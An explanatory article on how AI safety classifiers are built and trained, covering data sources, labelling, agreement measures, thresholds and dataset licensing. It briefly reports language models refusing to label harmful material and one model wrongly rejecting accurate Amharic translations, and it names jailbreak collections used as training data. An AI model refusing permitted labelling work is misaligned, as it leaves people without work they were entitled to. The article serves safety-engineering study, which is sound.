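# Training data for AI safety classifiers: sources, labelling cost and performance in new contexts

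## What is a safety classifier, and what does it learn from labelled examples?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model used to decide whether a user's prompt to a language model, or the language model's response, breaks a safety policy. The policy is a set of written rules, usually with categories such as violence, fraud or self-harm. Most safety classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are texts that a person or another model has given a label such as "safe" or "unsafe".

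The classifier is separate from the main language model and can check that model's input or output. An input classifier checks the prompt before the main model processes it, so blocking a prompt also avoids the computation needed to answer it. An output classifier checks the response before it reaches the user. It can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but the system may have to hold text back while the check runs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, some products screen only prompts or only responses, others screen both, and a single model can score a prompt and response in one call.

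Some responses look harmless when read without the prompt that led to them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt. Human testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as before, though the new rate is based on only two such weaknesses.

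### The common forms

Two older systems still shape the field. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's 2022 moderation system, a GPT model with eight small output layers, one for each category of undesired content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced Meta's system of the same name, a language model that took a list of forbidden categories and a conversation as input and generated its classification as text.

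Guards of the second kind are common in 2026. Artificial Analysis compared Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, among others. It also tested OpenAI's hosted moderation service and guards that take a policy from the developer when they are used, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. Some AI companies also build much smaller classifiers into their own models.

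Developers make a guard that writes its verdict by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on examples of one task. Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Their guard's first word is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the codes of the violated categories. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the probability of "unsafe" as the first word can serve as a score. Their labelled set had 13,997 prompts and responses, a quarter of them reserved for testing. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, used 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard.

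A text encoder turns the whole input into a list of numbers, and one or more small output layers, called heads, turn that list into scores without generating any text. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, fine-tuned an encoder of 395 million parameters with three heads: one for whether the request is harmful, one for whether the response complies or refuses, and one for whether the response is harmful. The encoder produces all three scores in a single pass. On public tests it matched a guard three times its size that writes out its reasoning first, using roughly a hundredth of the computation.

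Developers can also leave the pretrained model unchanged and train a small network on its embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) does this for the mixture of languages that people use in Singapore. The classifier adds 0.85 million trainable parameters to embeddings from an OpenAI model, and retraining takes under two minutes. The Singapore government uses it. The drawback is that a change to OpenAI's embedding model could force the team to retrain and test the classifier again.

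A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it monitors, the numbers the model already computes as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a somewhat more complex probe with about 350,000 parameters. It scores every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can raise an alert partway through an answer. Google DeepMind runs probes in Gemini, drawing on work Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it works only on the model whose activations it was trained on.

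Real systems mix these forms. One version of Qwen3Guard writes a verdict, while another has heads that classify a response token by token as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues' final design uses a linear probe to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned language model.

### How one label changes a classifier

Training nudges the parameters, example by example or in small batches, so that the scores agree better with the labels. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a single head on top of an embedding $h$. The head has a weight for each number in the embedding, written $w$, and a constant $b$. It computes a raw score $s = w \cdot h + b$ and converts it into a probability that the text is unsafe, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Let $y$ be 1 if the label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy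 loss, which Alfano and colleagues write out for a single label:

$$\ell = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is close to zero when the probability agrees with the label, and it grows without limit as the classifier becomes more confidently wrong. Its slope with respect to $s$ is simply $p - y$. One training step therefore changes the weights as follows, where $\eta$ is the step size:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y-p)\,h$$

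Suppose the prompt "how do I poison my neighbour's dog" is labelled "unsafe", and the classifier gives it a 0.20 probability of being unsafe. The error $y - p$ is 0.8. If the step size is 0.1 and the embedding's dot product with itself is 4, the update raises the raw score by 0.32 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.26.

The same update shifts the logit of any other text, with embedding $h'$, by $\eta\,(y-p)\,(h \cdot h')$, so the shift is larger for texts whose embeddings are more similar to that of the labelled prompt. "Which foods are poisonous to dogs" is a harmless question with much the same topic and wording. If it also started at 0.20, and the product of the two embeddings is 3, its probability rises to 0.24 although nobody labelled it unsafe. A bread recipe, with a product near zero, hardly changes. A "safe" label on the harmless question, or on one like it, pushes its probability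 back down. A safe example that is close to an unsafe one in topic or wording is called a hard negative.

In a fine-tuned encoder, the same error signal travels back through every layer, so training changes the representation of the text as well as the weights on top. A guard model that writes its verdict as text has no new head. As Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, training must therefore shift probability towards the verdict words within a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens.

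According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the differences between the two groups of examples, so the labels are in effect its policy. For example, under Llama Guard's rules, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, any response that does not link to health resources counts as unsafe, even if it is entirely supportive. Another company could reasonably label the same response safe, and the same base model trained on that company's labels would let it through. If labellers misread a rule or disagree about it, the classifier also learns their errors and inconsistencies. Researchers often measure agreement between labellers with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

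Llama Guard is a partial exception, since its input includes the list of categories. But the model still had to learn from labels to use that list. In some training examples, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the list and changed the label to "safe" but left the conversation unchanged, so the model had to use the list to classify both versions correctly.

### Thresholds, measures and rare events

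To turn a score into a decision, somebody must pick a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a separate threshold for each risk category, which flags a text if its score in any category exceeds that category's threshold. Qwen offers coarser control through a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as safe or unsafe.

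The usual measures of a classifier are these:

- Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, and is low if either of them is low.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier wrongly flags.
- AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one. It does not depend on a threshold.

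Recall, the false-positive rate and AUC stay the same whether unsafe items are common or rare. Precision and F1 do not. They depend heavily on the base rate, the share of unsafe items in the traffic, and in practice that share can be tiny. Markov and colleagues found that 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm. Take a million such prompts and a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds like a good one:

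| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Everything else | 9,996 | 989,604 | 999,600 |

Of the 10,356 flags, 360 are correct, which gives a precision of about 3.5% and an F1 of about 0.07. On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.94. AUC doesn't reflect the low precision either. If the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to an AUC of about 0.995. Accuracy is misleading here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.96% of the time. In its teaching material on machine learning, Google advises against using accuracy for imbalanced data.

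The figure of 0.04% is old, but newer ones are similar in size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate the precision in the example would be 4.3%.

At the original base rate and the same recall, half of the flags would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to 0.036%, or about one safe prompt in 2,800. This is why developers often choose an acceptable false-positive rate first and then measure recall at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues built classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial run. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as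 much as a missed attack. A false alarm on a hard negative, such as a student's question about a famous data breach, counted less than a missed attack.

Low precision is less of a problem when a flag leads to further review instead of a refusal. For example, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to flag content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model then reviews the flagged content.

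### Why safe examples matter

In the self-harm example, the classifier makes 10,036 mistakes, and 9,996 of them are safe prompts flagged as unsafe. One missed case may do more harm than many false alarms, so the number of mistakes alone does not determine where to set the threshold. But with so many false alarms, the safe examples in a training set need as much care as the unsafe ones, because the classifier learns from them what not to flag.

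Markov and colleagues found that their models sometimes scored the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. The training data contained 21 examples with that phrase, 17 labelled as undesired and four as safe, which the team thought was a possible cause. The models also gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples came from collections of tweets.

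Alderete and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained models of 400 million parameters on about 29,000 labelled prompts and compared them with a general model of eight billion parameters that was given only an instruction. Every trained model did better than the larger model on new prompts from the same collection. But the trained models flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, while the larger model flagged 2–3%. One possible reason is that 59.1% of the training prompts were unsafe, whereas Markov and colleagues found that 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's production traffic was unsafe. A better threshold would not have fixed all of the trained models, because those with a classification head also ranked prompts less accurately than the larger model on content-safety test sets from other sources.

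Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is used on, and it affects unsafe examples as much as safe ones. Markov and colleagues trained one model on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on OpenAI's own traffic. The public texts were mostly short, often from Wikipedia or Twitter, while the prompts OpenAI received were usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate. For self-harm, the classifier scored 0.063 out of 1 on a measure that roughly averages precision over all levels of recall. Adding 69,000 examples written to patch known weaknesses raised the score only to 0.086, but adding another 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic raised it to 0.621. Such samples are laborious to collect because unsafe texts are so rare. This is one reason for active learning, in which the current model is used to select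 what people should label next.

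## Where do the examples come from?

A product's existing traffic most closely matches the text its classifier will screen, but few developers can rely on it alone. New products have no traffic, outside researchers cannot see a company's traffic, and unsafe messages are rare even in busy services. Training sets therefore also draw on social media posts, released chat logs, commissioned prompts and datasets from earlier projects.

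### Production traffic

For each round of data collection at OpenAI, Markov and colleagues took a large random sample of production traffic and masked anything that might identify a person. They used active learning to pick texts from the sample for people to label, and also kept a random portion so that part of the training data had the same mix of content as the traffic.

A sample of real traffic shows what people do with a product, including things its developers never planned for, but it contains very little of the worst content. Hateful threats appeared in 0.017% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, so labellers reading a million prompts at random would find about 170. A sample also goes out of date. If the company opens in another country, last year's traffic is a poor guide to how the new users will behave.

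Masking has a drawback too, because it removes the names, addresses and account numbers that a classifier would need to recognise for a privacy category. Good examples of these are also scarce elsewhere. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small encoder to judge safety and find personal data at the same time. Only 108,702 of their 467,273 training examples had labels for names, addresses and similar details because, they say, well-labelled data is scarce. To test the encoder in Russian, they had to create 1,810 synthetic examples and have people check them.

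Privacy concerns also stop companies from sharing the production data they collect. OpenAI released a labelled dataset alongside Markov and colleagues' paper, but its texts came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from a language model. Other researchers can use it to test how well a classifier applies OpenAI's policy, but not how well it performs on OpenAI's traffic.

### Forum and social media posts

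Online posts are plentiful and show how people insult and threaten one another in their own slang. For some communities, they are almost the only source. Tan and colleagues used comments from Singaporean forums for LionGuard 2 because English datasets contain little of the local mixture of languages.

People who write online posts are addressing other people and seldom want a machine to do anything. A classifier trained on posts therefore gets many examples of abuse but few of dangerous requests, which are often politely worded. Posts also come without a model's response, so an output classifier cannot learn from them to tell a refusal from a harmful answer. Forums where people trade jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, are a useful exception. The prompts in the "Do Anything Now" collection, named after a famous jailbreak, came from such communities.

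Copyright and the platform's terms limit what a developer may do with a public post. For years Twitter's rules let researchers share large collections only as lists of post identifiers, so a published dataset shrank whenever users deleted their tweets.

### Released chat logs

Chat logs have the requests, follow-up questions and model responses that posts lack. WildChat collected about a million conversations by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations. ToxicChat contains prompts that people sent to Vicuna, an early open chatbot.

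WildChat's users chose a free research service and knew they were being recorded, so they are not typical, and some may hold back the kind of messages a safety classifier has to detect. Most of what they write is harmless, which makes the logs a good source of ordinary safe examples. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guards judge the reasoning that some models write before answering, using safe prompts from WildChat and unsafe ones from S-Eval, a collection of risky requests and attacks.

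WildChat's licence allows commercial use as long as the user credits the source. S-Eval's licence forbids commercial use and requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same terms, so Wu and colleagues had to apply those terms to TRACE.

### Prompts from contractors and red teams

A developer who cannot find examples can pay people to write them. Contractors can write examples for a rare category, and a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can write the kind of prompt that a determined user would try. The developer usually owns these examples, which avoids most licence problems.

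The best-known public collection of this kind is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022. Crowd workers held conversations with a language model, and in one part they tried to make it say something harmful. To build training data for Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from these conversations, generated new responses with a Llama model, and had Meta's red team label the prompt-response pairs.

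Commissioned prompts cover only what their writers can imagine, and somebody paid to play a fraudster may not write as a real one would. The developer also chooses the share of unsafe prompts, so that share can't be used to estimate the base rate. Attacks go out of date because people write them against the models available at the time. The HH-RLHF prompts, for example, were written before ChatGPT was released.

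### Earlier datasets, and how Nvidia built Aegis 2.0

Reusing a public dataset costs almost nothing, but the new user inherits its gaps and its licence. Nvidia wanted a training set that companies could use commercially. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, explain why three obvious candidates were unsuitable:

- ToxicChat has responses from Vicuna, whose developers trained it on ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations with licence restrictions of its own.
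- WildGuardMix, from the research institute Ai2, has about 92,000 examples, but GPT-4 generated 85% of the training portion. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models.
- BeaverTails has human labels in 14 categories, but its responses come from Alpaca, a model whose training data came from OpenAI's models.

The restriction reached BeaverTails in two steps, from OpenAI's output to Alpaca and then from Alpaca to BeaverTails. A developer who checked only the BeaverTails licence could miss it.

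Ghosh and colleagues also sorted WildGuardMix by topic and found little on child sexual abuse or on suicide and self-harm. Neither ToxicChat nor WildGuardMix's training portion has category labels, which a product needs to tell users why it blocked them.

The team then built Aegis 2.0 as follows:

1. They wrote a policy with 12 core categories, starting from the overlap between existing ones such as OpenAI's and Llama Guard's. They added "Other" for harms that the list had missed and "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases.
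2. They selected prompts from four public sources: HH-RLHF, the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, Do-Not-Answer (questions that a model ought to decline) and AART, which stands for AI-assisted red-teaming.
3. They generated a response to each selected prompt with Mistral-7B-v0.1, an open model that allows commercial use and often complied with harmful requests. They did not check whether the responses were coherent.
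4. This left too few refusals, so they instructed another model, Gemma-2-27B, to turn harmful requests down in several ways, for example by explaining the consequences or offering other help. That added 5,200 prompts with refusals.
5. Twelve annotators labelled whole conversations, with at least three judgements for each. When they chose "Other", they could describe the harm in their own words, and the team later sorted these descriptions into nine finer categories, such as malware and fraud.
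6. The team split each conversation's label in two. The prompt took the majority verdict. If the verdict was "safe", so did the response. If it was "unsafe", three language models voted on the response, because a conversation with a harmful request can still end in a harmless refusal.

The finished set has 34,248 items, made up of 16,880 prompts on their own and 17,368 prompts with responses. The team reserved 1,984 of the items for testing. Licensing also affected the last step, because the licence for Ai2's WildGuard classifier prevented the team from using it to label the data directly. Ghosh and colleagues instead chose the three voting models by how closely they agreed with WildGuard.

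The harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0 include jailbreaks from real-world interactions, prompts that paid crowd workers wrote for HH-RLHF, and prompts that a language model generated through AART, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the harmful prompts as coming from real-world interactions. The set was still good enough for a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on it, to beat Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from the same base model with unreleased data. The fine-tuned model also roughly matched WildGuard on three public tests, with well under half as many training examples.

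### Images that almost nobody may hold

Images of child sexual abuse are hard to obtain as training examples because possessing them is a crime in most of the world. Companies can detect known images by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of material that investigators have already verified. A new image has no fingerprint on file, so detecting it takes a classifier trained on real examples.

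In November, OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for child sexual abuse material with a model card, a document that sets out a model's data, performance and limitations. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children receives reports of such material in the United States. According to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI could train the classifier lawfully because the Center gave it controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

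Past cases include only the abuse that somebody discovered, and a developer who notices a gap cannot collect more examples to fill it. The gaps may be serious. OpenAI's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. Nobody has established the cause. There may have been too few such images in training, the racial tags may be unreliable, or the test set may be unrepresentative. Other researchers could normally change the training data and see whether the difference shrank, but almost none of them are allowed to hold these images.

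Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on third parties for its data, and that a classifier trained on the UK's national database would probably perform differently. They cannot make the comparison because no other developer of these classifiers publishes a model card. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI offers its classifier free, but only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the national center.

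### When public data starts to hurt

Most developers of text classifiers can start with public data and add their own later, an option OpenAI lacked for abuse images. Markov and colleagues did this in 2022, using public datasets to build a rough first model when they had few labels of their own. However, they advise using such data with care, because adding it "may hurt the model performance at a later stage", once there are enough properly labelled examples.

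Public datasets can make a well-trained classifier less accurate, partly because their labels follow different policies. Under OpenAI's policy, a text that quotes hate speech in order to comment on it is acceptable, but a dataset built to find offensive language might label the same text as hateful. Public labels are still useful when a classifier has had almost no training, since most hateful texts are hateful under both policies. After tens of thousands of correct labels, the classifier has already learned what the policies share. Adding public examples then mainly affects how it scores the texts on which the policies differ, and makes those scores less accurate.

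Differences in length and format also matter. A model trained on short public posts can learn to treat a single hostile phrase as enough to classify a text as harmful. That rule is reasonable for tweets but poor for the long prompts, with worked examples, that OpenAI received.

Markov and colleagues did not give up on public data. They tried to make the model represent both kinds of text in the same way, using a method called domain adversarial training. Alongside the classifier they trained a second small network, the critic, which reads the embedding $h$ of a text and gives it a score $c(h)$. The critic tries to make the average scores of public and production texts as different as possible:

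$$L_d = \left|\,\text{mean}_{\text{public}}\,c(h) - \text{mean}_{\text{production}}\,c(h)\,\right|$$

The encoder that produces the embeddings is trained to do the opposite. It minimises $L_c + 0.01\,L_d$, where $L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, so its embeddings should help to classify a text without revealing where the text came from. The critic needs only the source of each text, so it can be trained on unlabelled traffic. The method improved results on OpenAI's traffic both with and without labelled production data. This suggests that much of the problem with public data was its style, although the method cannot correct labels that follow a different policy.

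Later work supports the point about labels. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) pooled 1,918,565 examples from existing safety data and found that public datasets differed in their categories and criteria. They had a language model relabel everything under one scheme. Where the model disagreed with the original label, they ran it three more times and sent its unanimous corrections to experts. After this they kept 58.46% of the pool. Tan and colleagues also credit local data for much of LionGuard 2's performance.

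Guards trained on in-house data do not always score highest. Liu and colleagues' guard, with four billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.886 on ten prompt tests, while a Qwen3Guard model twice its size, trained with Alibaba's in-house data, averaged 0.852. Wu and colleagues compared 18 guards and found that PolyGuard, a multilingual guard from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 whose training data is public, was the best at judging prompts. Its F1 was 0.912, against 0.665 for Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained entirely on its own data.

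So in-house data doesn't guarantee a better classifier, and developers can get good results from public data if they clean it. But these comparisons used public tests, which favour public training data, and the guards also differ in base model and training method. None of the comparisons measured performance on a company's own traffic, as Markov and colleagues did. For a company with plenty of labelled traffic, the 2022 advice still looks sound.

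### How much the training sets overlap

Training sets have grown from about ten thousand examples to nearly three million. Wu and colleagues compiled most of the sizes below for the 18 guards they tested.

| Classifier | Labelled examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | 13,997, including a quarter for testing | HH-RLHF prompts and Meta's own data |
| LionGuard 2 (2025) | 26,207 | Singaporean forum comments, among other texts |
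| Nvidia's guard trained on Aegis 2.0 (2025) | 34,248, including 1,984 for testing | HH-RLHF and three other public prompt collections |
| WildGuard (Ai2, 2024) | 86,759 | The training portion of WildGuardMix, mostly from GPT-4 |
| GLiNER Guard (2026) | 467,273 | Includes the training portions of public datasets |
| DT-Guard (Ant Group, 2026) | 811,897 | A pool of existing safety data, relabelled and balanced |
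| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | 1.19 million | In-house data |
| PolyGuard (2025) | 1.91 million | WildGuardMix in translation, plus real conversations |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba, 2026) | 2.80 million | In-house data and an open set of about 200,000 |

These sets contain less independent material than their sizes suggest. The first three generations of Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma (which had only 10,500 training examples) and Aegis 2.0 all used data from HH-RLHF. Guards from three competing companies therefore learned partly from what the same crowd workers considered harmful requests.

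Much of PolyGuard's training data is translated. If it includes all 86,759 WildGuardMix training examples in each of its 17 languages, they would make up about 1.47 million of its 1.91 million examples. Translation trains a classifier in new languages but adds no new kinds of request, so a topic with few examples in WildGuardMix, such as self-harm, still has few in each language.

Reuse can also put test examples into a guard's training data. Alibaba trained another guard, Octopus, on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, the collection that supplied the unsafe prompts for TRACE. Octopus's training data may have included some of those prompts, or close variants of them. If so, the overlap helped little, since Octopus's F1 on prompts was 82.6%, well below PolyGuard's.

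The in-house sets are harder to assess. Qwen3Guard's examples and roughly 93% of YuFeng-XGuard's are not public, so other researchers cannot tell how many came from public data or whether any also appear in the public tests.

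## Who labels the examples, and how reliable are the labels?

Crowd workers, specialists and language models all label safety data, and all make enough mistakes to need checking. Developers rechecking public safety datasets have disputed up to a fifth of the labels. Some of those labels were simple mistakes, but many followed a different policy or reflected a judgment on which reasonable people disagree.

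### From policy to label

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, discusses a test prompt that asks for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you". Suppose another company labels that prompt under the harassment rule that Markov and colleagues wrote for OpenAI, which covers content that people may use "to torment or annoy individuals in real life". The rule alone does not determine the label, because one user might send the paraphrases to a classmate while another might be writing song lyrics.

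The company therefore needs a guideline that explains to labellers, with examples, how to apply each rule. Under it, a request for hostile text might count as harassment only if the user mentions a person who will receive it, which would make this prompt safe. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions force labellers to rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfere with the model's training. The team made its categories overlap as little as possible and divided some by severity. For example, it put a call to kill the members of a group in a different subcategory from a claim that they are dishonest.

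Several people then label the prompt independently, and the company combines their answers. Ghosh and colleagues used the majority label for Aegis 2.0. A stricter rule is to label a prompt unsafe if even one person does. Suppose each of three labellers wrongly marks a safe prompt as unsafe 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote then mislabels 2.8% of safe prompts, while the strict rule mislabels 27.1%. The strict rule misses fewer unsafe prompts, but a classifier trained on its labels will learn to flag too many safe prompts.

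Finally, an auditor who knows the policy well relabels a sample. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and items on which its auditors and outside labellers disagreed, then clarified the instructions and added examples. When the instructions change because of a difficult prompt, older labels on similar prompts may need to be reviewed.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. It is misleading when unsafe items are rare, because two people who mark nearly everything safe will agree on most items even if they barely read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

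$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labellers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each labeller used "unsafe" just as often but picked the items at random.

Suppose two labellers read 1,000 prompts. Each marks 50 of them as unsafe, and they agree on 950:

| | B marks unsafe | B marks safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
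| A marks unsafe | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A marks safe | 25 | 925 | 950 |

By chance, both would choose "unsafe" for $0.05 \times 0.05$ of the prompts and "safe" for $0.95 \times 0.95$, so $p_e$ is 0.905. Kappa is then $0.045/0.095$, or about 0.47. Although the labellers agreed on 95% of all prompts, each confirmed only half of those the other marked as unsafe. If both had marked half of the prompts as unsafe, the same agreement rate would have given a kappa of 0.90.

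Real labels can also have high raw agreement but a low kappa. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people label the answers that language models gave to nine sets of prompts, most of them jailbreaks. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. On the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, the three were unanimous on 92% of answers, but kappa was only 0.527. On AutoDAN, a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, they were unanimous on 83%, and kappa was 0.773. Nearly all the answers to the "Do Anything Now" prompts appear to have been safe, so chance would have produced most of the agreement on them.

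The average kappa over the nine sets was 0.786, which makes the labellers look a little better than it should. In two of the sets, every labeller gave every answer the same label. Kappa is undefined there because its formula divides zero by zero, but Suleymanov and colleagues counted both sets as perfect scores of 1. The other seven sets average 0.72.

### Careless errors and real disagreement

Labellers make careless errors when they are tired or skip a line of the guidelines, and they would probably correct these errors on a second reading. Having several labellers vote on each item removes most of them, because two people seldom make the same careless error on the same item.

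Voting works much less well when people read an item carefully and still disagree. Suppose 40% of a company's labellers consider a joke about men harmful. If the company picks three of them at random, the majority verdict will be "unsafe" about 35% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is picked. With 101 labellers the verdict would almost always be "safe", but about 40% of them would still disagree with that label.

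These differences partly follow the labellers' backgrounds. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan et al., 2023) analysed safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations by 252 people of different ages, genders and ethnic groups. The combination of a person's ethnicity and gender helped predict how safe they would find a conversation. A team that recruits all its labellers from one group may therefore get high agreement and still produce labels that many users would reject.

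When labellers disagree about whether an example is harmful, a company can settle the question by adding a rule to the guideline. Labellers who ignore the rule are then making errors, even if they disagree with it. The company can also keep the disagreement in the data with a third label, such as Qwen's "controversial". An agreement rate alone doesn't distinguish these differences of judgement from mistakes. For example, the people who labelled BeaverTails agreed on whether an exchange was safe 81.68% of the time, but the remaining cases could include both.

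### Crowd workers, experts and language models

Crowd workers make very large labelling projects possible. In one project, 753 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk cast more than 150,000 votes on whether 32,452 Wikipedia edits were vandalism. But crowd workers often have little training and may not know a long policy well enough to judge borderline items. Experts usually do better, as Google found when it compared crowd and expert labels, but there are too few of them to label a million examples.

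Language models can label that many examples, and developers increasingly use them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared all three kinds of labeller. The task was to judge whether a text was consistent with its source, so the results are only a rough guide to safety labels. The study combined the verdicts of four language models, each given four prompts, on 640 examples from four public datasets. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two researchers from the team labelled the example without seeing either label. They then discussed the cases they disagreed on, which is a good way to separate mistakes from differences of opinion.

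Depending on the dataset, 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. Across the four datasets, the models were right in only about 46% of their disagreements with these labels. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right over two-thirds of the time, so their confidence is useful for deciding which labels to check.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that language models label about as well as traditional annotators, or better. Their comparison somewhat favors the models. The crowd workers were among the least trained on the market, and the experts did not review examples where the models and the original labels agreed, so an error in both never counted against the models. Comparing the two is also getting harder, because many crowd workers now use language models to do their work.

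A model trained to avoid harmful material may refuse to judge it, and CourtGuard's instructions to its models begin by telling them not to refuse. Models are also unreliable in languages they know poorly. When Astroware translated harmful prompts into Amharic, it had a language model check that each translation kept the harmful intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate. The company stopped using this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

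Tan and colleagues therefore tested six language models against six people before letting any of them label LionGuard 2's training data. They used the Alt-Test, a method that Calderon and two other researchers proposed in 2025. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one of the people.
2. On each example, compare the model's label and that person's label with the labels of everyone else.
3. Test statistically whether the model matches the others about as well as the person does.
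4. Repeat this for each person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the six people's labels best, ahead of models from Meta, Mistral and Amazon. The team had all three label every training example and discarded the examples without a consensus. This produced a better classifier than labelling by majority vote, even when the team weighted each example by the share of votes for its label.

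The Alt-Test is a sensible check, and few other developers run one as careful. However, it measures a model's agreement with a particular group of six people. If all six misunderstand a slang term, a model that makes the same labelling errors will score well. Discarding disputed examples also leaves the classifier with fewer borderline cases to train on.

### Finding mislabelled examples

Markov and colleagues found that auditing a random sample and counting how often the labeller and the auditor agree is a poor way to check labellers when unsafe items are rare. A labeller who marks everything safe will still agree with the auditor on nearly every item.

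They audited each category separately instead. For each one, they picked 10 random items that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the current model rated more than 50% likely to be undesired. They used the first group to find items that labellers had wrongly flagged, and the second to find unsafe items that labellers had missed. They then calculated the labellers' F1, treating the auditor's labels as correct, and retrained labellers who did badly in a category.

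An audit of 20 items is enough to catch a labeller who has misread a rule, but not to measure accuracy precisely. If nine of the 10 items marked as undesired are labelled correctly, the true share of correct "undesired" labels could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to almost 100%. The second group depends on the model, so the audit will not find unsafe items that both the labeller and the model missed.

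Errors that get past the audits end up in the training set. To find them, Markov and colleagues periodically split the set in half, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. The split matters because a model can memorise and reproduce a wrong label it was trained on. The team flagged examples where the model's prediction differed from the label. They audited a random portion of the flagged examples and, if more than 30% were mislabelled, sent every flagged example for relabelling.

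This works well for scattered mistakes but poorly if every labeller has misread the same rule, because both halves then contain the mistake and both models learn it.

For DT-Guard, Liu and colleagues checked public labels with the language model GLM-5.1 and sent a correction to experts only if three further runs all supported it. If the expert rejected the correction, they removed the example. If the runs split two to one, they labelled the example "Borderline". These examples make up 5.5% of the final training set.

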